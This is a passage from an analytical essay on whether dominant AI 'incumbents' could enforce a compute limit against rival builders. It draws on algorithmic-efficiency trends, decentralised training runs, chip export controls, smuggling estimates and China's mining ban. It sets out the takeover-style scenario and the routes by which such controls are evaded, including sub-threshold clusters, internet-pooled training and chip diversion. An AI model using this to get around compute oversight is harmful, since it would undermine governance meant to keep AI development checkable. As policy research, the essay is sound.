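The table gives the result for each measured rate. It also gives the result if the builder waits and buys a better card for the same price, assuming gaming cards improve by 49 per cent a year, as data-centre chips have. The last column is for sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would leave unmonitored. At the same working rate as before, they do about a hundred times as much computation as the card.

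| Yearly fall in compute | Where the rate comes from | Years until one gaming card is enough | The same, if cards keep improving | Years until sixteen H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han | 28 | 15 | 17 |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 17 | 11 | 11 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
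| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The builder would then need up to another year to carry out the run. An error in the starting size matters less than an error in the rate. If the incumbents only needed to worry about runs ten times as large, the card would take about two more years at the threefold rate. Switching between the threefold and sixfold rates changes the time by more than four years.

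These dates could easily be wrong, mainly because they rely on a long extrapolation. Ho and colleagues found no gain of even 10,000-fold between any models in their 2024 data, and inferred the 22,000-fold gain from the trend. The gaming card needs a gain more than ten times larger, and they caution that they have no compelling evidence that extremely small models could ever match much larger ones. At 16- or 60-fold, the projection also extends a trend measured over about three years by at least that long.

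The card's memory may be a limit as well as its computing speed. The largest Llama 3 model needs sixteen H100s just to hold and run it, so future methods would have to shrink the model as well as the training run. Any given capability must also require some minimum amount of compute, although nobody knows how much.

The fall could also speed up, particularly if AI systems take over much of the research.

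I would not put much weight on any single row.

 At the slowest rate, a fixed compute limit might hold for a generation, and at the fastest it would fail within about three years.

### What a compute limit would do to research

A compute limit might slow the fall in the threshold as well as keep builders under it, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much they need. It lists 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and, for the paper that introduced each one, estimates the total FLOP of the experiments and the speed of the hardware they ran on.

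Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations researchers could have developed under a cap on compute. He considered two kinds of cap, one on the total operations a researcher may use and one on the hardware a researcher may own. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100 GPUs. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

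The draft treaty's limits are looser than that. Going by the figures in Barnett's list, 24 of the 36 innovations took less than 10²² FLOP, the treaty's lower threshold, and all 36 took less than 10²⁴ FLOP, its upper threshold. The treaty applies these thresholds to single training runs, while Barnett adds up all the experiments in a paper, so even more of the research would have fallen below the lower threshold.

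A hardware cap would mostly block research that is of little use to someone training a model on one small machine. Ten of the innovations used the equivalent of eight or more H100s, and Barnett classes eight of those ten as ways of training on large numbers of chips. Testing one of them, ZeRO, took very few operations but about fifty H100s' worth of hardware.

Counting innovations also gives them equal weight, though some are much more useful than others. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 per cent of the efficiency gains up to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. The gaming card in the projection could repeat them in about a week. So a cap strict enough to prevent the most valuable discovery on the list would have to cover machines that ordinary people own.

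A cap on compute could still have some effect. Barnett counts only published experiments, leaving out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. The transformer's inventors could publish a good result from one machine, but other people had to spend far more before anyone knew how well the design would scale. Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow algorithmic progress substantially if most gains depend on scale. The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because researchers may need little compute to invent a method but much more to find out how well it scales.

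Research is also using more compute. Among innovations that used a significant amount, total compute rose about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware used rose about 2.1-fold. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and caps at those levels might begin to slow progress. But researchers used that much compute partly because they had it. Under a cap, they would run smaller experiments, abandon poor ideas sooner and look for methods that suit small machines, which an enforcer would least want them to find.

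### Absolute and relative thresholds

All of these projections assume that the forbidden level of capability stays fixed, but the performance effect that Pilz, Heim and Brown describe would make the incumbents stronger over the same years. Whether builders become more dangerous depends on whether the threshold for danger is a fixed level of capability or one measured relative to the incumbents.

An *absolute threshold* is the compute needed for an AI that can do some particular thing, such as design a pathogen. It falls every year with algorithmic progress. A *relative threshold* is the compute needed for an AI that comes close enough to the incumbents to compete with them. If both sides have the same algorithms, any improvement helps both equally and cancels out, leaving only the incumbents' own compute:

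absolute threshold after t years = F₀ ÷ aᵗ

relative threshold after t years = s × G₀ × gᵗ

Here F₀ is today's absolute threshold and a is the yearly fall in compute. G₀ is the compute used to build the incumbents' best current model, g is the yearly growth in that compute, and s is the share of that compute a rival would need to be a threat.

This example assumes that F₀ and G₀ are both 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that the absolute threshold falls threefold a year, and that a rival needs 1 per cent of the incumbents' compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. After five years at these rates, the absolute threshold would fall from 5 × 10²⁶ to about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the relative threshold would rise over 3,000-fold, from 5 × 10²⁴ to about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

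New methods that work better at larger scale would widen the incumbents' lead over a builder with a few chips, and so would secrecy. A builder who discovered a method the incumbents lacked would narrow the lead. If the incumbents stopped adding compute, the relative threshold would stop rising, and cheaper hardware alone would then halve the price of reaching it about every 21 months.

Incumbents who feared only a contest for control of the world's resources could therefore let the absolute threshold fall and rely on staying ahead. They would have to keep expanding and be sure that a much weaker AI could not hurt them. If they could not be sure, as with biotechnology, they would have to keep lowering the compute limit no matter how far ahead they were.

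## Experiments in training AI cheaply or outside large data centres

OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. In March 2026, training an equally good language model cost about $48. Some groups have pooled machines over the internet and trained models about as good as one that Meta released in 2023. But no small group is publicly known to have trained a frontier model from scratch, and the largest pooled run used roughly a thousandth of the computation of a frontier run.

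### Repeating GPT-2

GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion parameters. In a note that Willison (2026) reproduces, Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, says OpenAI trained it for a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips. Karpathy has repeated the training with his free programs llm.c and nanochat, and other people have helped make nanochat faster.

| Date | Who trained it | Hardware | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
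| 2019 | OpenAI | 32 TPU v3 chips | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| 2024 | Karpathy, with llm.c | 8 H100s | 24 hours | $672 |
| January 2026 | Karpathy, with nanochat | 8 H100s | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| March 2026 | A nanochat contributor | 8 H100s | 2.02 hours | $48 |

The llm.c figures come from the Tom's Hardware article *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. A nanochat run counts as a success if its model beats GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests.

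These are rental prices. A machine with eight H100s costs around $250,000 to buy, so a builder pays $48 only if someone will rent one out. The code also runs on a single H100 in about 16 hours. By the project's estimate, the run takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would take the gaming card in the earlier projection about a week. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28* (Thomas, 2025) describes training a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on one such card, an RTX 3090.

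The cost fell about 900-fold, from $43,000 to $48, or 2.6-fold a year. If chips improved by 49 per cent a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, they would explain about 16-fold of the fall, and better methods and data would explain the remaining 55-fold or so. That remainder is 1.8-fold a year, near the bottom of the measured range, which fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most improvements save little on small models. The split is rough because chip rental prices do not follow chip performance exactly.

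In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, contestants train the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a fixed prediction error on eight H100s as fast as they can. The rules forbid changes to the training text, so the gains don't come from better data. The baseline, llm.c, took 45 minutes in May 2024. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counts 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the best time was 1.43 minutes. Most of this 31-fold gain came early. According to *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), the competition's page, contestants had cut the time to three minutes by February 2025, a 15-fold gain in eight months. Over the next 13 months they about doubled the speed.

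Nobody knows how much of this would carry over to large models. METR warns that training a model with 124 million parameters probably looks very different from training one with more than 100 billion. The contestants tried their methods on a bigger model once, in October 2024. At the time, they could train the small model about 3.5 times as fast as llm.c. At the rental prices they assumed, matching GPT-2 on one test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model cost them $233, against $576 for llm.c, so their advantage shrank to about 2.5-fold on a model 12 times as large.

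GPT-2 is also a very weak model by present standards. Karpathy compares using the $48 version to "talking to a kindergartener". A frontier training run, assumed earlier to be 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, takes about 12 million times as much computation as training that version.

### Starting from a released model

A builder can start from an existing model and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text, usually a word or part of one), then fine-tuning it into a chatbot on 14.8 billion tokens.

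At six operations per parameter per token, the first stage took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP and the second about 6.4 × 10²¹. At $3 an hour for an H100, the rate *nanochat* assumes, the computation would cost about $1 million for the first stage and $13,000 for the second. Ignoring memory limits, sixteen H100s would need 2.4 years for the first stage and 12 days for the second.

The fine-tuning seems to have changed the model's behaviour more than its knowledge. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model scored 67.1 per cent before and 67.4 per cent after, even though the second test included five worked examples. Lidin and colleagues report larger gains on tests where untuned models do poorly, such as mathematics and following instructions. A builder could probably redirect abilities a model already has for a few thousand dollars, which is different from adding new ones.

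Distillation, too, helps only up to about the teacher's level. Reinforcement learning may take a builder further. The model attempts many problems, a program scores its answers, and training makes the reasoning behind the better answers more likely. In its INTELLECT-2 run, the company Prime Intellect trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model this way with the help of more than 800 machines. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calls it the largest decentralised run of this type. Such training suits scattered machines because most of them only have to produce answers, and they can use a slightly out-of-date copy of the model while they wait for the next one. In INTELLECT-2, the machines producing answers did four times as much computation as those updating the model. Prime Intellect still chose a central site for its next, larger run, INTELLECT-3.

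Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. A small group can download these models, but the lag doesn't show what the group could train itself, because the companies behind the leading open models have large clusters. DeepSeek-V3, for example, is free to download, whereas repeating its training run on sixteen H100s would take fifteen years.

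The building threshold is therefore much lower for a builder who starts from such a model. Suppose a forbidden AI were one round of fine-tuning away from a released model, and fine-tuning took the same share of the original compute as it did for Covenant-72B. The release would then have cut the threshold 74-fold in a day. At threefold a year, algorithmic progress would take about four years to achieve the same cut. If the forbidden AI were far beyond any released model, the builder would still have to do most of the training and would save much less.

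Barnett allows for this by counting a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to cause catastrophic harm, or to help build another AI that would. By that definition, a model can be too dangerous to release even if it is harmless when its developer publishes it.

### Why slow connections hold training back

When many machines train one model, each works on different text and calculates an update to every weight. In ordinary training, they combine their updates after every batch of text so they all continue from the same model. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips in a data centre exchange updates several times a second.

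Home internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI works out the case of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, over connections that upload 60 million bits per second:

time per update = 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

The 2 accounts for sending and receiving, and each correction takes 32 bits. Training takes about 235,000 updates, so the run would last around 5,000 years.

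*Decentralised training*, which means training one model on machines in many places connected over ordinary networks, became practical when researchers found ways to send much less. In DiLoCo, a method from 2023, every participant has a full copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps. The participants then exchange only the overall change:

Δ = average over participants of (shared weights before the round − participant's weights after it)

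They use Δ to update the shared model and begin the next round from there. The DiLoCo paper reports that they could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance, which cuts the traffic by up to 500-fold.

Participants can also send a rougher version of their changes. In the Covenant-72B run, they sent only the 64 largest numbers out of every 4,096, rounded to two bits each, which made each message more than 146 times smaller. They kept a record of what they had left out and added most of it to the next round's changes. Because they also took 30 steps between exchanges, the total traffic was about 4,400 times less than in ordinary training. Each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication. INTELLECT-1, an earlier Prime Intellect run, spent about 8 minutes communicating for every 38 minutes of computing, on a model a seventh of the size.

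Sending less data makes training less efficient, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI reports that going from one DiLoCo participant to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 participants would need six times the compute of a centralised one.

DiLoCo also requires each participant to hold the whole model, which rules out gaming cards for anything large. Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralised training, instead divides the model among participants. In its system, described in *Agora* (2026), each participant holds one stage and passes results to the next, and no one ever has all the weights. This arrangement suits larger models better because doubling a model's width doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation, so the machines spend a smaller share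 of their time waiting.

Machines can also fail or leave, and in ordinary training one failure can stop the whole run. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version of DiLoCo in which groups of chips send their changes to a central program, which carries on once a minimum number of groups have sent theirs. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each chip failed once a year on average, which meant one failure somewhere every 13 seconds. The chips did useful work 40 per cent of the time when they formed a single group, and 86 per cent of the time when they were split into 16 groups. The real training runs used only about a thousand chips.

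Google's method is mainly useful to companies with enormous clusters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large firms that link their own data centres from communities that train over the internet. Only the communities resemble the small builders an incumbent would worry about. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a large-firm training run that would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites.

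### What groups have trained over the internet

The table lists four decentralised runs that trained a model from scratch. The last column shows how long the same computation would take on sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

| Run | Reported | Participants | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | December 2024 | Up to 14 at a time, with 8 H100s each | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 4 months |
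| Consilience, first run | 2025 | Approved contributors | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 17 months |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | Up to 20 at a time, with at least 8 B200s each | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 28 months |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 330 in total, mostly with consumer cards | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 7 weeks |

Covenant-72B is the strongest of the three models that Lidin and colleagues tested. They let anyone with suitable hardware join the training and rewarded contributors through a blockchain. A program checked whether a sample of the contributions reduced the model's errors, which helped to keep out careless or dishonest participants. At least 70 contributors took part, and the average round used the work of about 17. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes the same system's first live run, which produced a model with only 1.2 billion parameters.

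Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, against 65.6 for LLaMA-2-70B, a model of similar size that Meta released in 2023. It did worse on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where it scored 80.6 against LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3. Meta trained its model on nearly twice as much text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled, and part of the result may come from better data. Still, a network of contributors who could join without permission came close to matching a model that a large company had released less than three years before.

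More computation did not always produce a better model. Consilience used almost five times as much as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran. On MMLU, where each question has four possible answers, it scored 24.2 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

Pluralis-8B is the run closest to the popular idea of hobbyists training an AI on their home computers. Its 330 contributors joined and left over 40 days, and the computation they completed averages out to the output of about 19 H100s, a cluster that one small business could own. The run was a considerable technical achievement, but the consumer cards provided very little computing power in total.

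All these projects operated openly, recruited publicly and broke no ban, so their turnout is weak evidence of how many people would lend their machines to a forbidden project.

### How far such networks could grow

Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute assumed for a frontier run. Epoch AI gave the same ratio in December 2025, when it compared the largest decentralised runs with models such as xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI put the Covenant network's speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. But the settings that Lidin and colleagues report imply that 20 contributors processed 236 million tokens in a round of about 21 minutes, or only 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. That would make the data centre nearly 4,000 times as fast, so the gap in speed may be wider than the gap in compute.

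The compute used in decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's count, while the compute used in frontier runs has grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But growth since the end of 2024 looks slower. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 did about 15 months earlier, which is roughly a fivefold increase per year. At that pace the gap would not close, though two runs are a weak basis for a trend.

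Epoch AI thinks the methods could work at frontier scale and that gathering enough chips is the harder problem. To estimate how many machines people might contribute, it looks at two older networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. In 100 days at that rate, a network could perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as it took to train GPT-4. That assumes every machine always runs at its peak speed. At 40 per cent of peak, which is typical of data centres, the total would be under 10²⁵. Bitcoin's machines cost about $30 billion. They cannot train AI, but the same money would buy a site that could do a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that networks could grow to 30 to 3,000 times their current size but are unlikely to reach frontier scale this decade.

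That helps incumbents who only need to stay ahead, but it helps much less if they need to keep rivals below a fixed level of capability. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold a year, a network the size of Covenant's could match today's frontier in a little over six years without adding any machines. If the network also grew fivefold a year, it would take about two and a half years. Neither estimate accounts for the efficiency lost to slow connections, and both depend on a rate of progress that researchers disagree about.

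Each machine might be small enough to be legal on its own. Barnett says that governments could respond by lowering the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster, but that this would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive.

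## The record of controlling chip supply and banning a use of computers

Two governments have tried something like the enforcement an AI incumbent would need. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and in 2021 China banned cryptocurrency mining. The US controls have probably helped keep China's share of the world's AI computing power to about a tenth, but several hundred thousand banned chips seem to have reached China anyway. China's ban appeared to end mining there within weeks, yet by late 2025 the country again had about a seventh of the world's mining.

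### Where an enforcer could cut off supply

An AI chip passes through very few companies on its way to a data centre. A company such as NVIDIA designs the circuits, and TSMC prints them on silicon with ASML's machines. According to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, the most advanced of these machines is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The printed silicon, or logic die, also needs *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it working. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* separately tracks dies, memory and the packaging that joins them, because a shortage of any one can limit the number of finished chips.

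An enforcer who controls one of these steps can hold back a competitor who has mastered the others. Huawei designs its own AI chips and the Chinese company SMIC makes them, but SMIC lacks ASML's best machines and Huawei needs foreign memory. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's 2026 output of AI computing power will be less than 4 per cent of NVIDIA's, and that the share could be around 1 per cent by 2028 without foreign memory. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a separate estimate that Huawei will produce 1 to 2 per cent as much as the United States in 2026.

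Controlling a chip factory is not enough if its operator doesn't know who the customer is. TSMC made some of the dies in Huawei's chips, and it was under investigation for this when *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) reviewed the evidence.

The supplement to If Anyone Builds It estimates that copying the whole chip supply chain would probably take even an advanced country more than a decade. Barnett thinks tracking new chips is considerably easier than tracking those already sold. He mentions one speculative exception, a new way of making chips that needs no giant factory, but new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Incumbents who seized the factories could therefore stop most new supply quickly, but they would still have to deal with existing chips, which generally last several years.

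### How many chips exist and who has them

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents. The computing power companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at that pace, the stock will reach around 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

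A few companies own most of these chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The United States has received 72 per cent of what companies have sold since 2022, and China has received about 10 per cent, including the chips it makes itself.

An enforcer could find most of the world's AI chips by visiting five companies. But the other 29 per cent, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, was spread over many smaller owners. Finding a chip's owner also doesn't reveal who is using it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly all of them rented.

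These counts are rough because chip companies don't consistently publish their sales, so researchers estimate them from revenue, prices and analysts' reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most figures an uncertainty of about 1.5-fold in either direction. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April 2026 correction to the world total, which had been about a million H100-equivalents too high because researchers hadn't subtracted Oracle's NVIDIA chips from the "Other" category. That error was larger than the central estimate of all the chips ever smuggled into China. Incumbents with access to every seller's records could count chips much more accurately, but they would have to trust those records.

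### Four years of changing rules

The first US controls, in October 2022, covered chips, chip-making equipment and certain factories. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) explains that they banned the sale of AI chips above fixed performance thresholds to Chinese buyers, and applied to any chip made with US technology, wherever the factory was.

NVIDIA responded by designing slower chips that met the rules. The Commerce Department tightened the thresholds in October 2023, and NVIDIA designed another chip, the H20. China imported nearly $18 billion worth of H20s before the department began requiring a licence for them in April 2025. The United States lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports.

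In December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales to China of the H200, which does arithmetic as fast as an H100 and has more memory. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, issued a rule to consider licences case by case. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. If China bought them all, it would probably gain more computing power than smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025.

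The United States wants to hold back China's AI, sell American products and bargain over trade. These aims conflict, and its rules have shifted as the balance between them changed. An incumbent that wanted no human rival at all would have no obvious reason to relax its limits in this way.

### How many chips got through

In October 2023, CNAS guessed that smugglers would get between hundreds and the low thousands of banned AI chips into China that year. For 2024, Grunewald and Fist estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended their model to 2025.

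The newest estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which counts the chips once as they leave legal supply chains and again as they go on sale in China. The first count starts from court cases and news investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. In simplified form, the calculation is:

smuggled chips ≈ alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that came to light

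If half of the alleged chips arrived and a quarter of all smuggling came to light, the total would be 564,000, close to the full simulation's median of 530,000. The total would rise to 1.4 million if only a tenth of smuggling came to light, and fall to 176,000 if four-fifths did. Epoch AI considers that whole range of detection rates plausible. Because nobody has measured the rate for chips, it bases its central figure of about 25 per cent partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud.

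The second count multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who used no middleman. The median estimate is about 700,000 chips. The two counts roughly agree, but they are not fully independent, because both rely heavily on journalists and may include some of the same chips.

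| Estimate, in H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | | |
| Zakaria | | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The ranges are 90 per cent intervals. The first row gives Grunewald and Fist's 2024 chip count in H100-equivalents, which is lower than their original count because some of the chips were older A100s.

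Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched public records for individual transactions and found far less: 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutes over six months, and 50 shipments worth $13.4 million. It says these figures almost certainly understate the total.

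The controls' record would satisfy an enforcer who only has to stay ahead, but not one who has to keep everyone below a fixed level of computing power. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, but about a third of China's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* judges that smuggling was unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to come close to the largest US companies.

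None of these estimates include chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries, which US rules generally allow. A ban on building rival AI would have to cover rented chips too.

### The enforcers and the sellers

BIS had an annual budget of $191 million when Grunewald and Fist wrote, and the White House had asked Congress to raise it to $313 million for 2026. The agency had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia and reportedly only two in-house Mandarin speakers. Chinese law and a US–China agreement reportedly limit its investigations inside China, where reselling the chips is legal.

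BIS's budget is less than $10 for each H100-equivalent in the world, and it also has to cover controls on many other goods. An H100 costs about $30,000. Spending 1 per cent of that on guarding each H100-equivalent would cost $6 billion, roughly thirty times the agency's budget. The smuggling record is therefore weak evidence of how many chips would escape an enforcer who regarded every chip as a threat.

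Prosecutions have become larger. In March 2026, federal prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and accused him of directing a $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China through an intermediary in Southeast Asia. Fortune (2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty and that prosecutors did not name the company in the case. FDD (2026), another Washington think tank, calls the case a major success for law enforcement. Later that month, the Justice Department announced charges over a plot to send China $170 million worth of restricted chips.

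The Supermicro indictment alleges that the shipments took place in 2024 and 2025. If it is right, prosecutors acted after many of the chips had arrived. That delay may be acceptable to a government that wants to punish smugglers and deter others, but it is worse for incumbents trying to stop a training run, which might take only three months.

The companies best placed to watch the chips also make money by selling them. Grunewald and Fist argue that companies have an incentive to do only the minimum checking, because under US law an exporter commits a crime only by breaking the rules wilfully. The two also found that smuggled chips reached buyers within weeks and did not cost substantially more than legal chips in the United States. Epoch AI reports resale prices up to twice the manufacturer's, but even a doubling would suggest that sellers did not expect to be caught very often.

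The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports tighter controls, notes that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed there was "no evidence" of chip diversion. AI incumbents that owned the chip companies would not have to rely on a seller with a motive to deny diversion. Incumbents that relied on human companies might have to, and would need either large penalties or their own inspectors.

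The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location verification for advanced AI chips, to show where they are after they are sold. Its supporters say this needs no change to the hardware. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in spring 2026, according to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. The bill was then still at an early stage, and the controls had been in force for more than three years.

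### What DeepSeek did with the chips it had

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, two years into the controls. The company says in its technical report that the final training run used 2,048 H800 chips for about two months, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 per chip per hour. NVIDIA made the H800 for the Chinese market. It did arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, which kept it within the 2022 rules. The Commerce Department banned its export to China in 2023.

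Critics of the controls took V3 as evidence that shortages push Chinese companies to become more efficient. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes this argument more generally. It attributes recent advances to better memory management and synthetic data rather than the newest chips, and compares them with Huawei's release of the Mate60 Pro phone in 2023 despite US controls on 5G technology.

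Dario Amodei replied to the critics in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that V3 cost about what the existing trend in training costs would predict, and that DeepSeek had many more chips than it used for the final run. Amodei runs a competitor and favours the controls, but DeepSeek's own report also says the $5.6 million leaves out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled NVIDIA chips to develop its next model. NVIDIA said it had seen no evidence of this.

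Chip scarcity influenced what DeepSeek's engineers worked on. They put a lot of effort into hiding the delays caused by the H800's slow connections, which would have mattered less on an H100. Researchers under an incumbent's compute limit would probably respond in the same way. It is unknown whether scarcity made DeepSeek more efficient overall, because nobody can observe how it would have done with unlimited chips.

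The two sides disagree much less about the fact that would matter most to an enforcer, which is that DeepSeek trained a model near the state of the art using about 0.03 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the time, on chips that had been legal to buy. Companies can design chips that get around a limit written as a technical specification, and each revision comes too late for the chips they have already sold.

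### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin miners compete for rewards by running specialised computers that solve mathematical puzzles. In May 2021, a committee of China's State Council called for a crackdown on mining. China was regulating machines on its own soil, unlike the United States with its export controls, and it had a large police force and a state-owned electricity grid.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance uses the internet addresses of mining machines to estimate where Bitcoin is mined. It put China's share of the world's mining at 46 per cent in April 2021, close to zero in July and August, 22 per cent in September and 21 per cent in January 2022. The Centre pointed out that the sudden return suggests some miners had never stopped and had only hidden their location, so China's true share was probably never close to zero.

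Reuters reported in November 2025 that China's share had reached 14 per cent by the end of October, using data from the industry tracker Hashrate Index. The two sources use different methods, so the fall from 21 to 14 per cent may not mean much. World mining power had grown about sixfold since April 2021, so on these figures China had nearly twice as much as before the ban. Its miners may well have used less electricity, though, because newer machines do far more calculations per watt.

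Electricity supply greatly helped officials find the big mines. A mine that draws many megawatts needs a connection that a power company has to build and bill for, so officials could start from the power companies' customer lists. In June 2021, Sichuan province ordered power companies to cut off 26 suspected sites. This approach worked less well against small sites and those with their own power supply. The sixteen H100s that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored use about as much electricity as six common mining machines of the time, which used about 3.25 kilowatts each.

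Reuters linked the revival to cheap electricity and spare data-centre capacity in some provinces, where local officials and businesses could gain from mining. China had also banned the use of the machines without stopping Chinese companies from making them.

Cryptocurrency mining is easier to hide than training a frontier model. Each machine can work alone over an ordinary internet connection, so a miner can split a large operation into many small ones and lose almost nothing. Slow connections between sites would hold back an AI builder who did the same. Mining also pays a steady income, which gives many people a reason to break a ban. Mining bans are therefore a weak guide to AI bans while building an AI takes a large cluster, but they would become a better guide as the computing power needed fell towards what one small site could supply.

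Many Chinese miners moved their machines abroad, and world mining recovered from the ban within the year. A ban on building rival AI would probably have a similar result if several incumbents controlled different regions, but builders would have nowhere to go if a single incumbent controlled the whole world.

### Escaped chips and the number a builder needs

Barnett argues that even if most chips remain easy to track, a restraint regime could fail if there are enough untracked chips for a dangerous training run. A ban that accounts for 97 per cent of the world's chips, for example, could still miss enough to train an AI.

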